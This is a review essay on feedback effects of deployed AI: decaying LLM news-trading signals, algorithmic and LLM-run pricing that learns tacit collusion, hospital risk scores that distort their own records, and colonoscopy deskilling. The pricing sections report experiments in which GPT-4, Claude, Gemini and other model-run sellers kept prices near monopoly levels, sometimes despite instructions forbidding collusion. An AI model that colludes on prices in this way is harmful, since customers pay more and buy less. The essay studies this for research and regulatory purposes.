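Language models let many investors interpret the same news in similar ways at low cost. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good or bad for a company's share price. The October 2025 version of the paper covers 4,123 US companies and headlines from October 2021 to May 2024, all from after the model's training data ended. The simulated strategy bought stocks with good news and sold short those with bad news. For overnight news, it earned an average of 0.34 per cent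 a day before trading costs, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over the whole period. The ratio fell steeply over time:

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error | ChatGPT available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 | No |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 | From 30 November |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 | Yes |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 | Yes |

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain the fall with a model much like the share-price example above, in which wider adoption moves the first price closer to the language model's valuation. They call the evidence "suggestive", and the dates support their caution. More than half of the fall, 2.86 of 5.32 points, had happened by 2022, and the public had ChatGPT for only the last month of that year; *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) gives the release date as 30 November. The researchers used a version of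 GPT-4 from March 2023, so no investor could have traded on its answers for the first 17 months. Trading firms may have had other language models by then, but ChatGPT can't have caused the early decline.

The standard errors in the table are roughly calculated as 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, which assumes that daily returns are independent. The whole fall is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not just chance. But the drop from 2022 to 2023, which best matches ChatGPT's arrival, is 1.35, slightly less than its standard error of about 1.4. Later writers have sometimes left out the caution; *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), for example, cites the paper as showing that predictability declines as adoption expands.

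*Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similar decline in signals from general-purpose forecasting models between early 2023 and early 2025. The decline was steady, with no sudden change after the release of either version of TimesFM, one of these models. The paper attributes the decline to the market absorbing the signals. A decline caused by something else would look the same, because the comparison includes no market without the models.

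ChatGPT's outages come closer to an experiment, since they take the tool away from investors at times unrelated to the stock market. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume drops markedly during outages, especially for companies with recent news. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices also take longer to reflect information. So investors seem to trade on ChatGPT's answers, and their trades affect prices. A more direct test of decay would compare the headline strategy's returns during outages with its returns at other times. If adoption had weakened the signal, the returns should partly recover while ChatGPT was down.

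### Measured and assumed effects of AI adoption

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, simulated markets in which investors forecast with smaller or larger neural networks. As more investors adopted the larger network, the benefit of upgrading to it fell by 44 per cent, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the simulation's units, but remained positive. The benefit shrank because prices already contained much of the information the larger network could extract.

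The simulations also show how adoption can affect investors who don't upgrade. An investor who can forecast well from public records has less reason to trade on private information, such as a supplier's report of strong orders, so prices reflect less of it. In Shimao's mathematical version of the market, a measure of how clearly prices revealed private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors first used the better software, and to 2.07 after investors retrained on the new prices. In one example, much of the further decline came from investors who had kept their old software but retrained it.

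Shimao also tested part of the mechanism on 58,807 quarterly earnings results from US companies. Adding current market data, including the share price, cut a simple model's forecast error by 0.60 per cent and a richer model's by 0.14 per cent. The result supports the idea that better forecasters have less to learn from prices, but the test doesn't measure what happens as adoption spreads.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, give a more dramatic figure. They estimate that a trading signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. Their formula is

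half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the monthly rate at which a signal fades without AI, and δ is the extra decay from AI trading. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012, which gives a half-life of 58 months. For the half-life to fall to 18 months, δ has to be about 0.027, more than twice θ. The 18-month figure is a conjecture, because Meng and Chen calculate δ from values they chose for the share of institutions using AI and the similarity of those institutions' programs, and they check the theory against simulated portfolios and fund returns.

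The assumption of steady decay is also doubtful. A signal with a half-life of 58 months would lose about three quarters of its value in ten years. But McLean and Pontiff found that returns more than five years after publication were 0.34 points below their original level, a smaller shortfall than in the third and fourth years.

It also isn't clear that AI makes funds trade alike. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, cites research in which the returns of AI funds were less correlated. It lists decay from wider adoption as an unresolved issue for strategies that use language models to trade on news.

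### The Flash Crash

Trivedi and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a result of treating a game with many players as an optimisation problem for one. That afternoon, a mutual fund group's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analyses trading records from that day and the three days before. The traders who normally buy from sellers and resell the same day never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. Prices fell sharply, then recovered after a five-second pause in trading. The most active of these traders, the high-frequency traders, kept to their usual trading pattern during the crash, while slower market makers changed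 theirs. The program affected the market it was selling into, but the train-test-deploy gap as Trivedi and colleagues define it also requires counterparties to adapt to a policy, and the most active ones did not. The crash is therefore a weak example of the gap, and better evidence that a very large order can overwhelm a market even when the fastest traders behave as usual.

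## Pricing algorithms that learn against each other

Traders who learn the same signal compete its profits away, but two shops whose software learns from each other's prices may both end up earning more, at their customers' expense.

Suppose two online shops sell similar phone cases that cost them €1 each. Every day 1,000 people either buy from one of the shops or buy nothing. With the demand formula used in most of the experiments below, the competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single day's trading, is about €1.47. At that price each shop makes €223 a day, and neither can earn more that day by changing its price alone. If one owner controlled both shops, the most profitable price would be about €1.92, and each shop would make €337 a day.

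If both shops charge €1.92, one can cut its price to €1.66 and make €412 that day, while its rival makes €200. A developer who treats the rival's price as fixed would recommend the cut. But the rival then has a reason to cut too, and if the shops keep responding this way, prices fall to €1.47. If each shop's program instead matches any cut the next day and keeps its price there, both shops then make €292 a day. Compared with leaving its price at €1.92, the shop that cut first gains €75 on the first day and loses €45 on each later day, so it is worse off by the end of the third day. A program that learns from its own results may therefore learn to stop cutting. Prices can then stay high even though the owners have never spoken and nobody told either program to cooperate.

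Economists call this tacit collusion. Many use the term only when sellers keep prices high by punishing rivals that lower theirs, because a program may also charge too much if it has failed to find a better price.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn such punishments by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. In the basic version, two sellers choose among 15 prices, and each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations, and with 15 possible replies to each, the table has 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total profit from charging p in situation s, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program revises the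 entry it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + γ × best entry for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. The programs choose prices at random at first, then gradually shift to charging the price with the highest estimate.

Q-learning was designed for Markov decision processes, whose rules are fixed, but here each seller's rival is learning too. Calvano and colleagues call each seller's problem "inherently non-stationary". No theorem guaranteed that the programs would settle, but nearly all of them did. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random exploration. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of the range, this took 850,000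 periods on average.

They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

In this section, π is the average seller's profit after the programs settled, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Its average ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the settings. For the phone-case shops, a Δ of 0.85 would mean a profit of €320 a day each.

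To find out what kept prices up, the researchers waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, it cut to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both programs then gradually raised their prices, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven periods. The program that had undercut lost money by doing so in more than 95 per cent of cases.

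Programs with no memory can't punish a price cut, and they earned little more than competitive profits. Programs that gave future profits very little weight also priced almost competitively. Collusion weakened with more sellers but didn't disappear. The average Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most such experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that commercial pricing software commonly uses it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites studies in which seemingly collusive prices arose because the programs had explored too little. Poor exploration alone would not explain why a program in Calvano and colleagues' simulation responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price and then returns to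 the old price.

### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

The programs in that simulation had hundreds of thousands of periods to adjust to each other. A real company would probably train its program in a simulator, because charging random prices to customers is expensive. The program would then interact with a competitor's program for the first time in the market.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained many pairs of Q-learning programs, which reached a Δ of between 0.70 and 0.87. They then had programs from different pairs compete in the same kind of market, and profits fell on average to about the competitive level. If the programs kept their trained policies, collusion did not return however long they played. When the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, Δ was on average 72 per cent lower than in training, and the seller with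 lower costs kept most of what remained.

The researchers blame overfitting. Two pairs of programs can settle on the same high price but punish price cuts in different ways, so a reply that leads back to high prices with one partner may lead to low prices with another. When the programs were allowed to keep learning, they earned somewhat more than competitive profits from the start and eventually returned to a fairly high level of collusion, but this took a long time. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, or 19 years at one price every five minutes.

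A company that relied on its training results would therefore see profits well below its forecast. The policies are fixed, so neither program adapts to the other, and profits fall only because the rival is different from the one in training. This is not the cause that Trivedi and colleagues describe. When the programs adapt further, they recover much of the lost profit.

Some programs colluded even with rivals they had not trained against. Eschenbaum and colleagues gave each program only its own last price as input, which forced it to learn simpler patterns, and in some markets the high profits carried over to new rivals. Because these programs have no data on a rival's price cut, they can't punish it in the way Calvano and colleagues observed. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that companies might achieve lasting collusion by coordinating how they design their software.

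*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) cites research showing that a pricing algorithm may even lower a seller's revenue when competitors follow fixed rules instead of learning.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used these records to study every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers therefore looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

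A well-managed station might buy the software and also earn higher margins for reasons unrelated to it. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head office is unlikely to base its decision to adopt on conditions at one station.

Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by about 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre, when both did. Better demand forecasts should have helped stations without competitors too, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

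The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), also covers markets with three stations and again finds that margins rise only if every station adopts. In a summary article, coauthors Clark and Ershov (2023) put that increase at almost 40 per cent. The published version used four signs of adoption and found fewer adopters, about 20 per cent of stations, so the main result does not depend on the original way of identifying them.

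Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Assad and colleagues take this as evidence that the software learned to collude. The timing is consistent with this, but the records end in December 2018, so they include only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

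It is also unclear how the software could have learned so quickly. A station that changed its price every five minutes would make about 105,000 changes in a year. Calvano and colleagues' programs usually needed far more than that to settle, although they began raising prices much earlier. Commercial software may learn faster than Q-learning, or competing stations may have bought the same program, which could have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov note that the data don't show which software each station used.

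### Sellers run by language models

Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for each of two sellers in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written the period before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or the identity of its rival.

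The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the goal was profit. The other encouraged the model to consider risky or aggressive strategies and reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, GPT-4 agents given the first version already knew that lower prices sell more, so the reminder in the second version did not give agents new information.

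Some of the model's notes included the aim of avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected its prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from earlier points, replacing the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices were then substantially higher. Such plans can therefore keep prices up, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans explicitly mentioned a price war, so the test doesn't show how much of the overall effect these plans explain. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2 and when the sellers use different algorithms.

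Lee studied mixtures more systematically, with four sellers run by the cheapest models from four companies. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column of the table measures how well customers did, where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the competitive outcome.

| Sellers | Δ | Average price | Customers' benefit |
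|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

Δ can be low even without competition. The GPT sellers' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00, and customers did worse than they would have under a cartel.

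Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Prices were close to the competitive level in markets with one of each model, while pairing Gemini with Claude produced the most collusion. The differences between particular mixtures are uncertain, because after correcting for multiple comparisons, Lee found no significant difference in the main test between any of the seven mixtures and its single-model counterparts.

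These results still suggest that a model's performance against copies of itself poorly predicts its performance against other models. Claude sellers had a Δ of 0.79 when competing only with each other, 0.95 alongside Gemini, 0.27 alongside DeepSeek and 0.16 in the market with one seller of each model. The model that keeps prices high may also gain less than its rivals. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers across all the markets responded to a new undercut by lowering their price only 22 per cent of the time. DeepSeek could therefore keep its slightly lower price, and ended with a Δ of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini.

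### Who gains when sellers adapt

Trivedi and colleagues expect algorithms that adapt to one another to produce a train-test-deploy gap, and they cite Calvano and colleagues' simulation as an example of such adaptation. The simulation illustrates endogenous non-stationarity well, since each program changes the conditions the other faces, but it is a poor example of a system undermining itself because both sellers gain.

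Suppose the phone-case shops' records come from a time when both charged €1.47. A forecast based on those records would give each shop a profit of €223 a day. If the programs then learn to collude with a Δ of 0.85, each shop makes €320, so the gap (forecast minus actual profit) is −€97. The proposition Trivedi and colleagues offer to support their claim doesn't apply here, because it assumes that other parties' adaptation harms the deployer, whereas here the harm falls on customers. If both prices rise to the monopoly level, customers lose about €390 a day through higher prices and purchases they no longer make, while the shops gain about €230 between them.

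A price cut can be self-undermining. Based on records of the rival charging €1.92, a cut to €1.66 looks profitable, but it leads to a loss once the rival matches it. A program that has learned to predict this loss will keep its price unchanged, which sustains the collusion. Customers in this market would be better off if the programs ignored each other's responses and kept cutting prices.

### Courts and regulators

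In most countries, whether collusion is illegal depends on whether the rivals communicated. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software on its own therefore breaks no rule, even if the software learns to collude.

American plaintiffs have mostly challenged a different practice, in which competitors allegedly give private data to the same pricing provider and accept the prices it recommends. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Fisher (2025) describes such lawsuits over rents (against RealPage and Yardi), hotel rooms (against Cendyn and Caesars) and health insurers' payments (against MultiPlan). *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) reports that similar concerns now extend to potatoes, pork and poultry. It also quotes a RealPage executive on the software's part in a 14.5 per cent rise in Nashville rents: "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

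In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, the sellers have no common provider and share no private data, so a court could rule against every company in these lawsuits without deciding whether it is legal for independent programs to learn to keep prices high. The US Justice Department has nevertheless warned companies that it expects them to understand their pricing software. Daniel Glad, a senior official in its antitrust division, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

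Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. A program that colludes with its training partner may price competitively against programs it didn't train with, so an authority that tested it only against unfamiliar programs could wrongly approve it. For language models, the authority would also have to test the model with the exact instructions a company uses, since Fish and colleagues found that small changes in wording affected prices.

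Telling a model not to collude may not be enough to prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied language-model sellers that choose how much to produce. According to Lee, banning collusion in their instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. It could also be hard to decide which seller to punish. In Lee's market with Gemini and DeepSeek, a regulator that fined the sellers keeping prices up would fine Gemini, although DeepSeek made more from the higher prices.

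## Hospital risk scores and the clinicians who work with AI

A hospital risk score, like the readmission model in the first section, can look less accurate because patients are doing better. The opposite can happen with pricing software, which may earn its owners more than they forecast while customers lose out.

Suppose a hospital uses a score to predict which patients will deteriorate, meaning they will need intensive care within a day. Of the 1,000 patients on its wards, the score flags 100. If staff did nothing different, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the 900 unflagged patients. But staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents two thirds of the deteriorations. Only 20 flagged patients now deteriorate, and the other 80 look like false alarms in the records, even though 40 of them would have deteriorated without treatment.

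| | If staff ignore the score | If staff act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Deteriorations the score flagged | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Patients who stay well and had no flag | 880 of 920 (96%) | 880 of 960 (92%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 880 of 900 (98%) | 880 of 900 (98%) |
| All deteriorations | 80 | 40 |

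The first three measures of accuracy get worse even though the score makes the same predictions. The fourth doesn't change because staff treat unflagged patients as they did before.

The train-test-deploy gap is forecast performance minus actual performance, and its sign depends on how the hospital measures performance. If the hospital measures the share of warnings that come true, the gap is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points, so the system is less accurate than forecast. If it counts the patients who stay well, the gap is 920 − 960 = −40 patients, so 40 more patients stay well than forecast.

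When someone retrains the score on these records, the new version estimates a 20 per cent risk for patients like the 100. If the hospital flags only patients above 30 per cent, it no longer flags any of them, staff stop treating them, and 60 deteriorate again. The next version estimates their risk at 60 per cent, so the hospital flags them again. The bookseller's system alternates in a similar way when its sellers respond strongly.

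Telling the model who received treatment may not solve this. In these records, 20 per cent of treated patients deteriorated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so the model could learn to associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that this often happens with models not designed to estimate treatment effects.

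### Retraining in simulated intensive care

Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in a 2023 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used records of 130,000 critical care admissions to Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the first five days of intensive care. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios.

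In the first, the hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it. After one retraining, the model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of patients without the event whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

In the second scenario, the hospital used a model for kidney injury and later built a mortality model, whose specificity was 8 to 15 per cent lower because the first model's use had affected its data. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains this with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model that helps staff prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so later records understate how dangerous the patients' original condition was. A team building the mortality model might not know that the other model had influenced its data.

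In the third scenario, both models were in use at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. If staff act on the kidney warning, the mortality prediction made at the same moment is already out of date. The hospital could collect fresh data before the second prediction, but this can be expensive or impractical.

How much accuracy a risk score would lose in a real hospital depends on how often staff act on its predictions and how well the treatments work. Researchers have to assume both in a simulation. If doctors mostly ignored the score, the records would hardly change.

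Retraining can still be the right response to other kinds of change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on those from 2018 to 2023. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Without retraining, the AUC averaged 0.875. Retraining every six months raised it to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. All the drift was exogenous, because the model existed only in the simulation and no one could have acted on its predictions.

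### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

A prediction can also lead staff to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It trains a model on past patients to predict survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

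Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learns survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent. The hospital then stops treating the fast group, the only one in which radiotherapy improved survival, and 20 more of those patients die within six months.

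The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. In the ward example, the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.71. Both models end up with the same AUC, although the ward model halved the number of deteriorations and the other led to 20 early deaths.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if some group of patients does worse after deployment while the AUC stays the same or rises. They prove that such models exist even in a very simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Deployment then changes the treatment of only one group, so the hospital can work out from the change in AUC whether that group gained or lost:

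| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worst outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worst outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the ward score in the last. The researchers suggest using the table only to look back at a model that a hospital launched without a proper trial. In most hospitals, past treatment probably varied between doctors, in which case the table may give the wrong answer.

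The paper contains proofs and numerical experiments but no patient data. It shows that harmful self-fulfilling prophecies don't require extreme treatment effects, but not how common they are. The situation is realistic, though. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

A second theorem in the paper concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 60 per cent risk, 60 per cent go on to have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on past records and in use, staff have either kept treating patients as before or changed treatment only where the change did not affect outcomes. The ward score is not calibrated in use, because it predicts a 60 per cent risk for patients of whom 20 per cent deteriorate. This gap reflects the benefit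 the hospital wanted. If the gap were zero, the score would be useless for deciding whom to treat. A hospital that only wants to know how many beds it will need can still aim for a gap of zero.

### Checking a score that is already in use

Low accuracy in a working hospital is therefore hard to interpret. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an independent check that found an AUC of only 0.63 for a sepsis model already in clinical use. The model may have been poor, or staff may have prevented some of the sepsis it predicted, and the AUC alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

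Ansari and colleagues tested how large the distortion could be by altering a published model's patient records to simulate staff treating more of the patients it flagged and preventing some of the bad outcomes. The AUC fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model did not change. In a second simulation, the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points. The measured share of events that the model caught was about 40 per cent too low, and the measured share of its warnings that were correct was about 65 per cent too low.

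A hospital could avoid the distortion by withholding the score for some patients at random. If the ward did this for 10 of its 100 flagged patients, about six of those 10 would deteriorate instead of two, so four preventable deteriorations would occur. The hospital would learn that roughly 60 per cent of the warnings are still correct, with a margin of error of about 30 points. Ansari and colleagues think withholding the score becomes harder to defend as doctors come to rely on it and it becomes part of standard care.

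Tracking patients' outcomes doesn't require withholding anything, but the results are ambiguous. If outcomes don't improve, the score may be inaccurate, doctors may distrust it, or there may be no effective treatment. If outcomes do improve, the cause may be the season or some other change in care.

Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation instead:

true share of correct warnings = observed share − (score's effect on the event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

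In the ward example, the score flags a tenth of patients and lowers the event rate from 8 to 4 per cent, an effect of −0.04. The calculation gives 0.2 + 0.04/0.1 = 0.6, which is the true share. The hospital can't observe the 8 per cent once the score is in use, so it has to estimate the effect from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it. If the hospital believed that treatment had prevented 30 deteriorations instead of 40, it would get 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the score had got worse.

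In simulations, the method's estimates were close to the true accuracy. In practice, the hospital would have to account for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, and it cannot test whether it has done so. The method also assumes that the score affects care only through its warnings, which may not hold if doctors can see the scores of unflagged patients.

Even a correct accuracy figure doesn't show whether patients benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance, a measure that would not detect a model like the radiotherapy one. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to record how and when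 predictions influence care, because most of the proposed remedies depend on that information.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In the examples so far, doctors' decisions have changed but their abilities have not. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a hospital where experienced radiologists lose the ability to read scans unaided because AI does it for them. The radiologists then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and the AI learns from the readings they confirm. Researchers have tested part of this hypothetical scenario in colonoscopy.

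In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that these systems raise the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

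Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system. The centres introduced it in November and December 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The study excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

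Without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. With AI, the rate in the later period was 25.3 per cent.

If the AI caused the fall, a trial that began after the launch would have been misleading, because using AI would already have changed the doctors in the comparison group. The trial would have shown a gain of 2.9 points with AI (25.3 against 22.4 per cent), even though the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than before anyone used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this effect may have inflated the benefit in earlier randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is difficult to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

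The figures also suggest a large train-test-deploy gap. A centre that added the average gain from the trials to its own earlier rate would have expected about 36.5 per cent with AI, but the actual rate was 25.3 per cent. The doctors' adaptation may explain some of this gap, but only if they really got worse.

### Other explanations for the fall

The biggest problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covers 795 examinations from before the AI launch and 1,382 from after it, some with AI and some without. Patients from the waiting lists may have fewer adenomas than the centres' earlier patients, and the study had no comparison centres without AI to show the effect of the suspension alone.

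Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age group and sex left the result almost unchanged. Zhou still expects some differences to remain, because the two groups of patients differed in several ways. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

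Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, by 12.1 and 8.4 points. Regression to the mean may explain this, but it is a weaker explanation for a decline at all four centres. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell by only 2.9 points. That difference could be chance, because with so few doctors, a change in the patients of two or three of them could have a large effect. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so there is no sign that the endoscopists missed more of the most dangerous growths.

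In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but question whether it is harmful. They think endoscopists who trust the AI to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

### Results from Norway and Japan

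A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with those from the Polish study, which Mori also worked on.

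| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian study, only the less experienced group's rise from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted ratio in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a fall of that size is unlikely to have happened among the experienced Norwegians. The result for the less experienced group is weaker evidence because they had about 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations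 in that phase.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case it would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on, which fits this explanation.

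Okumura and colleagues studied the question in Japan over three years. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who started with detection rates of at least 25 per cent kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system. Three years of practice could also have offset some loss of skill.

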